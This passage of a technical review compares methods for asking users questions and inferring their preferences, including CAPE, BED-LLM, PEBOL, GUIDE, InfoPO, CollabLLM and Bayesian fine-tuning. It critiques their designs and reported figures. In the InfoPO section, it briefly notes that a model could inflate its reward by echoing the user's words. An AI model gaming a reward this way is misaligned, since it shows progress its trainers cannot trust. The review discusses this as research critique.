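| Random selection | Not tested | About 80 |
| CAPE's rule | Not tested | 80.8 |

The most informative missing result is the one in the top right. It would need no new training, since researchers could pass the replies from the GRPO policy's existing conversations to the belief model. That model already scores about 80 with random questions. If the GRPO policy's questions are no worse than random, they should do about as well, and nearly all of the difference between the methods would come from inference. A much lower score would mean that reinforcement learning had taught the policy to ask questions that are worse than random.

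The bottom-left cell would test the opposite combination, in which the language model writes the profile from CAPE's questions and the replies. If the profile were still poor, better questions alone would not be enough to produce a good one.

The comparison also covers just one form of reinforcement learning, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with a single score at the end of each conversation. The two other versions of the policy changed the simulated user or the list of criteria, but not the reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) used GRPO with an extra reward after each question, based on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, and a bonus for asking only when a request was ambiguous. On a set of financial questions, its seven-billion-parameter model asked for clarification in 87% of ambiguous cases and 26% of clear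 ones. This shows that a model of similar size trained with GRPO can learn to ask selectively, but the model asked about missing facts, not preferences, so the result does not show that the same reward would beat CAPE.

The filter on criteria puts fixed questions at a further disadvantage. Six criteria appear in all three of the profiles that Li and colleagues print for Lan, Lila and a lighting technician named Miriam, even though the tasks are a mathematics problem, a social scene and a medical case: preferred format, depth of explanation, interactivity, simple language, problem complexity and step-by-step structure. A fixed list of questions about these criteria would suit many users, but the filter removes criteria of this kind. The policy that asked Piotr about detail and terminology might therefore have done much better on the unfiltered data. The filter makes sense for testing whether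 a system can find unusual preferences, but it makes the result a poor guide to how well a fixed questionnaire would work in practice.

A smaller concern is that CAPE's softmax rules picked questions partly at random on AIME and SocialIQA, which may have inflated its adaptivity there. On MedQA and CommonsenseQA, CAPE always picked the question with the highest score, and its adaptivity was still 49.2% and 43.3%, about twice GRPO's. The claim that CAPE adapts more often therefore doesn't depend on the two tests with random selection, although their exact adaptivity figures are hard to interpret.

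### Criteria that appear only in new problems

CAPE's regression for a criterion needs training profiles that include that criterion. But Bose and colleagues divided the data by problem, so a test problem can have criteria that no training problem has. Their filter removes only criteria that fewer than three users care about. Each problem has 50 users, so a criterion such as transfusion-related complications can pass the filter even if it appears in only one problem. If that problem is in the test set, the regression has no examples to learn from. Bose and colleagues don't explain what CAPE predicts in this situation.

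A regression can use the correlations to predict one preference from another only if both criteria appear together in some training problems. How often they do depends on the number of criteria, which Bose and colleagues give as 400 per test in one place and 400 across all four tests in another. Only 400 per test fits their filter, because with 100 criteria per test and 15 per problem, the average criterion would appear in 15% of the problems, above the filter's 10% limit.

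With 400 criteria per test, the average criterion appears in about 4% of problems, or three of the 80 training problems if each test has 100 problems, as in PrefDisco. If criteria were spread evenly, two given criteria would appear together in only 0.1 training problems on average, and about 90% of pairs would never appear together. Related criteria probably occur together more often, but a regression for a new problem would still often have to use pairs that never appeared together in a training profile.

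Each regression has only 28 inputs, enough for replies about 14 other criteria. To accept replies about any of the 399 other criteria in a test, it would need 798 inputs. With 28, the model needs some way to match the criteria of a new problem to the inputs it trained on, and the published description doesn't give one.

The ablation shows that the correlations helped, so some information must carry over to the test problems, though it may be quite general. Lan's profile has 12 preferences at level 5, while most of Lila's are at level 4. If simulated users differ in how extreme their preferences are overall, a reply of 5 to any question justifies raising the predictions for all other criteria, including those new to the system. A language model that writes profiles one persona at a time could easily produce this pattern. The pattern would improve CAPE's score even if CAPE had not learned that,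 for example, people who want detail also want worked examples.

Splitting the data by problem also means that the test problems are new, but the users may not be. PrefDisco has 100 personas. If Bose and colleagues drew their 50 users per problem from those 100, almost every persona in the test would also appear in training, with similar tastes on other problems. Neither CAPE nor the GRPO policy receives the persona's name, but both could learn patterns specific to those 100 personas.

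Two further checks would show how far CAPE's results extend. The first would score criteria that appeared in training separately from those that did not. The second would hold out personas as well as problems, so that the belief model has to infer the preferences of personas that were not in its training data.

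## Bayesian question selection using a language model's own beliefs

CAPE needs complete profiles of earlier users and a fixed list of criteria, and the developer of a new product may have neither. Bose and colleagues leave free-form questions and the automatic discovery of criteria to future work. Other researchers replace the trained belief model with a language model, which suggests what the user might want, writes questions, and estimates how each possible user would reply. An ordinary program then does the Bayesian calculation. This method takes no training, but it works only as well as the language model's suggestions and estimates.

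### Narrowing down a list of products

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested a simple version of this idea on a simulated shopping task. The customer wants one of ten products, and the system can ask only yes-or-no questions. At each turn, GPT-4 suggests eight questions and predicts how a customer who wanted each product would answer. The system asks the question with the highest expected information gain, removes every product that doesn't fit the customer's answer, and repeats the process with those that remain.

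Each product here determines the reply, so the reply is uncertain only because the product is. The information gain therefore equals the entropy of the reply, and the best question splits the remaining products most evenly. GPT-4 doesn't reliably find such questions by itself. In an example with six phone cases, it first asked whether the case was plastic, which was true of five of them, and it needed five questions in all. Asking whether the case was red would have separated two cases from the other four. That question has an expected gain of 0.92 bits, compared with 0.65 for the one about plastic, and after it two more questions are always enough to identify the case.

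In 150 shopping tasks, the system found the right product more often after three questions than GPT-4 did after four, even when GPT-4 reasoned in writing before each question. But the test favored the method because GPT-4 also played the customer, using the same prompt that predicted the customer's replies, which gave the system an essentially perfect model of its user. With a real customer, one unexpected reply would remove the product they wanted from the list.

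### How BED-LLM chooses a question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, removed the need for a list of options and for definite replies. The name stands for Bayesian experimental design with large language models. A hypothesis, written θ, can be anything the model can put into words, such as the name of an animal or a paragraph about someone's taste in films. Each turn has five steps:

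1. Sample hypotheses. The language model lists varied hypotheses that fit the conversation so far.
2. Reject the inconsistent ones. For each hypothesis, the model estimates how likely the user's earlier replies would be if it were true. The system discards the hypothesis if any of those replies has a probability below 0.2. Hypotheses that survived the previous turn stay on the list if they also fit the latest reply.
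3. Propose questions. The model writes a set of varied multiple-choice questions.
4. Estimate the information gain of each question from the probabilities of its possible replies.
5. Ask the question with the highest estimate, and add the reply to the history.

The second step is necessary because language models often suggest hypotheses that contradict the conversation. In one game, earlier answers had established that a mystery person was male and associated with civil rights, but GPT-4o mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Language models also tend to repeat the same few hypotheses. When Choudhury and colleagues sampled 200 guesses separately at one point in a game, most were the names of a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. BED-LLM therefore requests a whole list at once and gives every remaining hypothesis the same weight, regardless of how likely the model is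 to suggest it.

This filter is cruder than Bayes' rule. Suppose a user says yes, and that reply had a probability of 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.25 under another. Bayes' rule would multiply the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by 3.8, but BED-LLM keeps both with equal weight. A hypothesis under which the reply had a probability of 0.15 stays excluded for the rest of the conversation, because it would fail the same check every time. If users gave replies this unlikely under their own profile to one question in ten, the true profile would remain after five questions only 59% of the time.

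For N hypotheses and a question x with possible replies y, the estimate in step 4 is

EIG(x) ≈ H[p̂(y | x)] − (1/N) Σ_n H[p(y | θ_n, x)],

where p̂(y | x) = (1/N) Σ_n p(y | θ_n, x).

As in Krause and Guestrin's formula, the first term is the entropy of the reply, and the second is the average entropy that would remain if the true hypothesis were known. The language model supplies the probability of each reply directly, so the system doesn't have to sample replies repeatedly. The estimate may not need many hypotheses. In one check, ten hypotheses ranked five candidate questions in the same order as 85 did.

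The direction of the calculation also matters. With a language model, predicting a reply from a hypothesis and inferring a hypothesis from a reply can give conflicting probabilities, whereas in a consistent probability model both directions give the same result. BED-LLM predicts replies from hypotheses because a model's uncertainty over a few short options is easier to measure, and more meaningful, than its uncertainty over every possible paragraph about a person.

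### Why an unpredictable answer need not be informative

Choudhury and colleagues use an example to explain why the estimate needs its second term. A system meant to learn someone's taste in films could ask about their favorite ice cream. The answer would be hard to predict because people's favorites differ, but it would reveal nothing about films.

Suppose the system has four hypotheses about the user. All four give equal probabilities to chocolate, vanilla and strawberry. Two of them give a 90% probability that the user will answer yes when asked whether they enjoy subtitled films, and the other two give 10%. The table gives the results in bits.

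| Question | Entropy of the reply | Entropy if the profile were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite ice cream | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Subtitled films | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A system that picks the question with the most unpredictable reply asks about ice cream, while one that uses information gain asks about subtitles. Piriyakulkij and colleagues assumed definite replies, which removes the second term. Under that assumption, the system would have to assign a flavor to each kind of film fan, and would then treat a liking for vanilla as evidence about films. Leaving out the term doesn't save time, because both terms use the same probabilities.

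### Results on 20 Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM mainly on the game 20 Questions. The system has to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing without being given the list of targets, which has 100 of each kind. A separate copy of the language model is given the target and answers the questions. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates in percent, with standard errors of up to five percentage points.

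| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting: the model just asks | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Even splitting of the hypotheses | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM, but picking the most unpredictable reply | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question by its own judgment | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM, but inferring hypotheses from replies | 70 | 55 | 26 |
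| BED-LLM, but without rejecting hypotheses | 25 | 52 | 19 |

Splitting evenly is almost as good as the full method on animals. Most questions about animals have a clear answer, such as whether the animal lays eggs, so ignoring the second term does little harm. The second term matters more for celebrities and things, probably because more of the questions are vague or debatable. The full method beats the version that picks the question with the most unpredictable reply by 22 points on celebrities and 15 on things.

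The version in the last row takes its beliefs straight from the conversation in the model's context, without checking them against earlier replies. Its success rate on animals falls to 25%, compared with 45% for simple prompting. Calculating information gain from bad beliefs can therefore be worse than not calculating it, although this version did slightly better than prompting on celebrities.

Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, found a related weakness in a system that recommends rental homes. A language model interviewed simulated users and then set a numerical weight for each feature of a home, but these weights were a worse starting point than using the same fixed weights for everyone. The system did better when the language model only ranked the features by importance and a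 program drew the weights at random, with a wider spread for features near the top. This improved accuracy in predicting choices between two homes by 25%. Language models seem better at producing plausible candidates and rankings than at stating a complete set of numerical beliefs.

BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different language model answered the questions, so the advantage doesn't depend on the questioner and answerer sharing the same assumptions. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions without BED-LLM. The results also vary with the model's size, which is relevant to whether structure matters more than size.

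### Film preferences and running time

The second test is closer to personalization. Choudhury and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to turn the film ratings of each of 200 real MovieLens users into a paragraph about that user's taste. A language model then played each user. The system asked five questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above". After every reply, the system recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated them from 1 to 5.

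BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from prompting, but the gain was smaller than in 20 Questions. Choosing the question with the most unpredictable reply was no better than prompting, as the ice-cream example suggests. BED-LLM's lead was clearest when the model asking the questions and the model simulating the user came from different families.

One likely reason for the smaller gain is that a recommendation can be partly right. A widely liked film may get a decent rating from someone whose taste the system has misjudged, whereas a wrong guess in 20 Questions gets no credit. The system also aimed for only five hypotheses per turn, which can't cover much of the variety in people's tastes. The profiles came from real ratings, but no real user answered the questions or judged the recommendations.

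BED-LLM is much slower than prompting. With Qwen2.5-72B, playing all 100 animal games took 26 minutes with prompting and 2 hours 29 minutes with BED-LLM. The even-splitting method took about as long as BED-LLM because it also has to work out the answer to each candidate question under each hypothesis. That step seems to take most of the time, since the version that skips it and lets the model pick the question by its own judgment took only 45 minutes. The version that infers hypotheses from replies took more than 41 hours. CAPE needs only a small calculation with about 12,000 weights during a conversation.

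BED-LLM repeats its calculation for every question it asks each user. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues instead train a language model to ask informative questions directly (*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*). *CA-BED* (2026) still does the calculation during the conversation and extends it to plan several questions ahead.

### Why the choice of question matters more than in CAPE

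In CAPE, choosing questions by a rule instead of at random changed the score by about 0.01 points on a five-point scale. In BED-LLM, choosing questions by their calculated information gain instead of letting GPT-4o pick them directly raised the success rate by 22 to 36 percentage points.

Part of the explanation is that CAPE chooses from 15 criteria relevant to the task, so even a random question is about how the answer should be written. When questions can be any free text, most possible questions are useless, and a language model may propose some of them. One of Choudhury and colleagues' illustrations includes the question of whether a person was born in the 19th century, after the system has already learned that they were born in the 20th.

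The game is also scored differently from PrefAlign. A player whose good questions have narrowed the possibilities to two animals still has only an even chance of winning. PrefAlign gives partial credit, and the population average reaches 75.5% of oracle without any questions. The game has no equivalent of this average. Its best next question also depends heavily on earlier replies. For example, asking about feathers is pointless once an earlier reply has shown that the animal is a fish. In CAPE, correlations between preferences make the questions partly interchangeable, because replies about different criteria can lead to similar predictions.

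The film test fits this explanation, since it allows partial credit and the gains were smaller. A longer version of 20 Questions also fits, since the other methods partly caught up when Qwen2.5-72B could ask 50 questions. Careful selection seems to matter most when the system can ask few questions relative to how much it must learn. An assistant that adjusts the style of its answers is closer to the film test than to the game, so the improvement from 45% to 93% is a poor guide to what it would gain.

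The two ablations used different baselines, however. Bose and colleagues compared their rules with random selection, while Choudhury and colleagues compared theirs with the language model's own choice, which could be better or worse than random.

### Searching for the best item

A system that only has to recommend something doesn't need to learn everything about the user. Austin and colleagues designed their method, PEBOL, to find the best item in a list. It uses *Bayesian optimization*, a family of methods for finding the highest value of an unknown function from a few noisy measurements. In PEBOL, that function is how much the user would like each item.

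PEBOL keeps a separate belief about each item, in the form of a Beta distribution over values from 0 (dislike) to 1 (like). The distribution has two parameters, α and β, which both start at 1, and its mean is α/(α + β). After each reply, a small language model estimates the probability w that the item's description fits the preference the user has just expressed. The update is

α ← α + w and β ← β + (1 − w).

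Suppose the user says yes to children's films, and w is 0.9 for *The Lion King* and 0.1 for *Titanic*. The expected liking rises from 0.50 to 0.63 for *The Lion King* and falls from 0.50 to 0.37 for *Titanic*.

To choose a question, PEBOL first picks an item. One rule, *Thompson sampling*, draws a random value from each item's distribution and picks the item with the highest draw. Another, *upper confidence bound*, picks the item with the highest plausible value. Both favor items the user probably likes and items about which little is known. GPT-3.5 then finds a short phrase that describes the item, such as "patriotic", and asks whether the user wants something of that kind.

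Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL on restaurants, films and recipes, with 100 simulated users who each liked one item. They measured success after ten questions by mean reciprocal rank. A system scores 1 if the right item is first on its list of ten recommendations, 1/2 if it is second, and so on, or 0 if it is missing. With 100 items, a random list would average about 0.03.

| Method | Restaurants | Films | Recipes |
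|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini-Pro alone | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| PEBOL, best rule | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

PEBOL scores highest on all three datasets, but its lead over Gemini-Pro is only 0.01 on recipes, and the table uses whichever rule did best on each dataset. Much of the lead also depends on giving GPT-3.5 a list of the phrases PEBOL has already asked about. Without that list, the score with Thompson sampling fell from 0.27 to 0.16 on restaurants, slightly below Gemini-Pro's.

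The rules for picking items often performed similarly. Even picking at random improved recommendations over time for restaurants and films, though not for recipes. As in CAPE, this may be because the system can hardly ask an irrelevant question, since every topic comes from the description of an item it could recommend.

Ten yes-or-no replies could in principle distinguish 1,024 items, so a score of 0.27 with 100 items leaves a lot of room for improvement. PEBOL learns slowly partly because a reply never rules out an item completely. This probably helps when users are inconsistent, though. When Austin and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the replies with random ones, PEBOL still generally outperformed the language models used alone.

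### Starting from survey data

PEBOL starts by treating all items alike, and BED-LLM starts from what its language model generates. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from data about real people, though it lacks complete profiles for its task, recommending investment portfolios. Its *priors*, or beliefs before a user gives any input, come from a national survey of US investors.

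A program searches the survey for groups that differ from the average. For example, if investors aged 55 or over score 12 points below average on a 100-point measure of how far ahead they plan, the program proposes a rule that older investors have shorter time horizons. It ignores differences of less than 10 points and groups smaller than 5% of the sample. A developer can accept, edit or delete each rule before it affects any user.

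During the conversation, GUIDE keeps 200 weighted guesses about how much the user cares about each dimension, such as risk or fees. Each guess implies a ranking of the portfolios, and GUIDE looks for questions that should reduce uncertainty about this ranking. It therefore avoids asking about preferences that wouldn't change the ranking, but it still scores a question higher for settling the order of two portfolios it would never recommend.

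GUIDE can ask users to choose between two portfolios, say which of two dimensions matters more, or say whether a limit is absolute. It can also interpret free text. In a *discovery* phase of at least two turns, a language model proposes dimensions that the system did not start with.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on 75 portfolios and five simulated investors, with 50 conversations of 15 turns for each investor. They compared it with PEBOL and with OPEN, the system from *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), which asks users to choose between pairs of options. The table shows the average *regret*, or how much less the recommended portfolio is worth to the investor than the best one available.

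| System | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE, pairs only, no priors or discovery | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| GUIDE, pairs only, with priors | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| GUIDE, pairs only, with priors and discovery | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| GUIDE, complete | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute GUIDE's early lead to both the survey priors and discovery, but adding the priors alone made no difference. GUIDE also doesn't use the priors until discovery is over, so they are unlikely to explain its low regret after one turn. No version had discovery without priors, so it is unclear whether the survey data helped at all. The clearest benefit comes from letting the language model add dimensions that the developer had not listed.

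The complete system got worse after turn 5, while the version that asked only about pairs kept improving until about turn 8 and then leveled off. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late questions of a different type disturbed estimates that were already good. In normal use GUIDE stops asking once its ranking is stable, which should limit the decline.

GUIDE's lead over OPEN and PEBOL may be partly due to its language model, since GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 and the other two used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The simulated investors also valued portfolios by a weighted sum of features, which is close to the form GUIDE assumes. GUIDE had a smaller advantage over language models that asked questions and recommended portfolios without Bayesian methods. It reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and was only competitive for the other three. Tiwari and colleagues have not yet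 tested GUIDE with people, whose preferences may not fit a weighted sum as well.

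## Training language models to ask and infer with richer feedback

BED-LLM calculates the value of each candidate question while the user waits. Training can do that work before the user arrives. Bose and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy that did worse on average than asking nothing, but it learned from one score per conversation, which didn't directly show which questions had helped. Other researchers have trained language models with richer feedback, such as a score for every question, other people's answers, or the guesses of a Bayesian program.

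### A score for every question

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, a 2025 method for agents that search for information before answering, rewards each turn for bringing the model closer to the correct answer. The training program knows this answer, a, and checks how probable the model finds it after each turn:

r_t = π(a | h_t) − π(a | h_{t−1}),

where h_t is the conversation up to turn t. The last turn receives the usual outcome score instead. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), which builds on this method, each reward costs one extra pass through the model. The rewards are especially useful when every attempt in a GRPO group gets the same final score, because the rewards for separate turns can still differ.

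In the earlier example of clinicians and lay patients who ask about back pain, a clinician who says yes to technical terms raises the probability of the right type from 0.50 to 0.82, so the question gets a reward of 0.32. One clinician in ten says no, which lowers the probability to 0.11 and makes the reward -0.39. The average reward over all users is 0.25. A question about bullet points, which both types answer almost alike, has an average reward of 0.005. The reward therefore ranks the two questions correctly, but only when averaged over many conversations.

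*TIPS*, another method for search, takes the probability of the correct answer from a separate teacher model. It computes the rewards from differences in a running score, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With a seven-billion-parameter model, its average exact-match score on seven question-answering benchmarks was 11.8% higher than PPO's.

Preferences have no single correct answer, but a simulated user has a hidden profile, so training could use the probability of that profile instead. Hartmann and colleagues describe a related method from February 2026, ΔBelief-RL, which rewards increases in the probability of a hidden target. Its benefits carried over to customer service and personalization tasks that were not used in training.

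Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, found a way to reward questions without knowing the answer. Their program takes the message the model wrote after a user's reply and computes its probability twice, once with the reply and once with the words "No information found" in its place. The reward is the average difference per token:

r_t = (1/L) Σ_k [log π(y_k | h_t, o_t, y_<k) − log π(y_k | h_t, ∅, y_<k)],

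where o_t is the reply, ∅ is the placeholder and y_1, …, y_L are the tokens of the next message. A question earns a lot if its reply changed what the model did next. The program adds this reward to the outcome score and gives it more weight when the final scores in a group are nearly equal.

InfoPO outperformed GRPO-based methods by 14% to 16% on tasks that included working out what a user wanted, writing code with the user and using tools. It also remained effective when a different language model simulated the user. These tasks are closer to preference elicitation than search is, though many also involve missing facts.

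Kong and colleagues proved that success requires a minimum amount of this information. For example, a system needs at least 2.5 bits to identify one of ten equally common user types 90% of the time. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, so the system must ask at least three such questions. However, the proof compares the model's message with its average behavior over all possible replies, while the algorithm compares the message with the model's behavior given the placeholder. If the placeholder makes the model behave unusually, the reward overstates the information.

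The reward also measures any influence a user's reply has, whether or not that influence is useful. A model could raise its reward by repeating the user's words in its next message, since those words are much more probable after the user has said them. Kong and colleagues checked for irrelevant influence and found high rewards concentrated on turns that mattered to the task.

### Judging a question by what follows

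A question can also earn credit from the rest of the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulate several ways a conversation might continue after a message and average the scores of those continuations:

MR(m_j) = E[R(conversation) | everything up to and including m_j].

R combines success at the task with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Each message gets its own score, but computing it requires simulating many extra turns. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and computation, and judging messages only by their immediate quality did worse. In one coding example, a complete program based on unconfirmed assumptions scored higher on immediate helpfulness, but a message asking about those assumptions earned a higher multi-turn reward.

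Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of task with simulated users. The table gives results for the version trained with online DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse messages. BLEU measures how closely the wording of the finished document matches the document the user had in mind.

| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Coding (% passed) | Mathematics (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
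| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the better baseline, but the scores start low, so the gains are only 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. The mathematics set has 200 problems, so four points is at most eight problems.

To test transfer, they took the model trained on coding and gave it clear and ambiguous questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The gap between the two rates grew from 7 to 25 points, so the model had learned something about when to ask, though it also asked more unnecessary questions. The improvement did not extend to finding preferences. In Bose and colleagues' comparison, CollabLLM scored slightly below the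 same base model with a prompt.

### Learning from other people's answers

A developer who has complete profiles can use them to teach the questions directly. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, borrowed an idea from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise from degraded ones. They degraded profiles of film tastes and trained a model to restore them:

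1. Gemini 2.0 splits a profile into labeled facts, orders them from general to specific, and writes questions that would reveal them.
2. A program deletes the facts step by step, beginning with the most specific, until the profile is empty.
3. Gemma 7B learns to produce, from each partial profile, the question that would recover the next missing fact.

In one example, the program first deletes a user's limited interest in animated musicals, then their favorite directors, and finally their favorite genres. The model trains on these steps in reverse, so it learns to begin with genres.

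Montazeralghaem and colleagues had the trained model ask a simulated user up to ten questions, then compared the rebuilt profile with the true one. ROUGE and BLEU, which measure shared wording, rose from 0.40 to 0.68 and from 0.28 to 0.49, respectively. The model asked about genre and era early and about humor and atmosphere later.

This training uses complete profiles, as CAPE does, and avoids reinforcement learning. However, the model learns to copy an order that Gemini chose because it sounded natural, and general questions aren't always informative. The method also fills in only what the user has said, whereas most of CAPE's gain came from inferring the rest. The wording may have improved partly because the trained model was familiar with the profiles' vocabulary. Montazeralghaem and colleagues tested the method only on films, so it is unclear whether the questioning skill transfers to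 other domains.

Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, took the opposite approach. They trained a language model to predict answers and left the choice of questions to a calculation. Their data are the questions and answers of many earlier people, such as students who took a test. The program joins each person's answers into one text, in random order, and trains the model to maximize

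Σ_t log p(Y_t | X_t, earlier questions and answers),

where X_t is a question and Y_t is that person's answer. To do well, the model has to learn what a few answers reveal about the others. A student who fails a word problem involving division and decimals may be weak at either, and answers to simpler problems help to tell which.

For a new person, the system simulates possible answers to each candidate question and picks the question with the highest expected information gain about the answers it has to predict. A survey might ask five questions to predict a person's answers to a thousand others. Wang and colleagues reason that anyone who had seen a very large number of a person's answers could predict the rest, apart from random variation. They therefore treat uncertainty about a person as uncertainty about the answers that person hasn't given yet, so nobody has to define user types or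 the form of a profile.

The system outperformed the baselines in 20 Questions, opinion polling and student assessment, both at choosing questions and at predicting the remaining answers. These tests used new people but familiar kinds of question. In effect, the system replaces CAPE's regression with a language model. For learning preferences, this might mean that earlier users don't all have to answer the same questions, and that the model can use its knowledge of language to handle a criterion no earlier user was asked about. The system still needs records from a large population, which a new product doesn't have.

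### Learning from a Bayesian program's guesses

Predicting true answers should eventually teach a model the correct probabilities, because those predict the answers best on average. With limited training, another training signal can work better. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a Bayesian program's guesses, even though many were wrong.

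The task is to recommend flights over five rounds. In each round, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user preferred. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user has one of five attitudes to each feature, from strongly wanting a low value to strongly wanting a high one. That gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who has no preferences. With so few possibilities, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. This Bayesian assistant picked the user's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

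Qiu and colleagues generated ten conversations for each user, 6,240 in all. They trained one version of each model to give the user's true choice in every round and another to give the Bayesian assistant's recommendation. The table shows accuracy after five rounds, in percent. The models trained only on flights, so the last two columns measure transfer.

| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
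|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | True choices | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | True choices | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | True choices | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 68 | 59 | 69 |

The Bayesian guesses were a better training signal than the users' true choices in all nine comparisons, probably because they contain less noise. Suppose that after one round, the evidence gives flight 1 a 60% chance of being the user's favorite and flight 2 a 40% chance. In 40% of such conversations, the user's true choice is flight 2, for reasons the evidence doesn't yet show. The Bayesian assistant guesses flight 1 every time, which is the best guess from that evidence.

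The shopping result matters most for practical use because it involves real products with long descriptions, for which nobody can easily write an exact Bayesian program. A model can apparently learn to update its beliefs on a task simple enough for such a program, then use some of that skill elsewhere. Training directly on shopping data still worked better. The models are given users' choices and ask no questions, so the experiment tests inference but not question selection.

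### What the trained models believe

A model could imitate the Bayesian assistant without holding any beliefs about the user. To find out whether Qiu and colleagues' models do this, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined their internals in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. Gemma agreed with the Bayesian assistant's recommendation 84% of the time after training on the assistant's guesses, and 69% of the time after training on true choices. The version trained on guesses also made more sensible errors. When it was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the third choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the version trained on true choices.

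Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate the probability of each preference from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered these probabilities from both trained versions, and the probabilities from the version trained on Bayesian guesses were closer to the assistant's. The probes recovered very little from the untrained model.

Information that a probe can read may still not affect the model's decisions. To test this, the researchers averaged the model's internal states over many conversations in which the user clearly had one preference, such as for short flights. They then blended this average into the model's states during other conversations and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when the new belief required it. The version trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77, and the one trained on true choices scored 0.52. A model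 that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5.

They also had an ordinary program choose the flight using the beliefs the probes had read. Agreement with the Bayesian assistant rose from 84% to 86% for one version and from 69% to 78% for the other. The gap between them shrank from 15 points to 8, so roughly half of it seems to come from the beliefs and half from how the models use them. Replacing beliefs had a smaller effect on Llama than on Gemma and almost none on Qwen, so the evidence that training creates beliefs the model acts on comes mainly from Gemma.

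Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar split with reinforcement learning. They rewarded models for reporting accurate probabilities, for choosing the best action, or for both. The reward for beliefs was 1 − (p − p*)², where p is the reported probability and p* the correct one. Training on beliefs did not necessarily improve decisions, and models trained on decisions chose better actions without forming more accurate beliefs. The second result suggests that these models had found a shortcut to good decisions. Bose and colleagues' GRPO policy may have done something similar when it learned to write profiles that suit a typical user. Training on both rewards improved both beliefs and decisions, but the gains depended on using the same prompt format in training and testing.

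Sun and colleagues also tested newer models without extra training. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5.5 made no consequential errors on the simplest problems. As the problems became harder, models that had been perfect on the simple ones made errors mainly in their beliefs. The untrained models in Qiu and colleagues' main comparison are much older, so their near-random accuracy on flights probably understates what current models can do.

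### How close training comes to explicit Bayesian methods

Wu and colleagues compared their models only with untrained ones, as did Montazeralghaem and colleagues. Kong and colleagues compared theirs with prompting and other forms of reinforcement learning. None of these comparisons included an explicit Bayesian method. Qiu and colleagues compared their models with a Bayesian assistant, and found that their training closed 70% to 89% of the gap between the untrained models and the assistant, while training on true choices closed 36% to 56%. The Bayesian assistant knew every possible preference and how each one determined the user's choices, which no real system does.

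When real people made the choices, the result reversed and the trained models did better than the Bayesian assistant. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to people choosing inconsistently. The Bayesian assistant also started with equal probability on every preference, although most people prefer cheaper flights. A version with more realistic starting probabilities would be harder to outperform.

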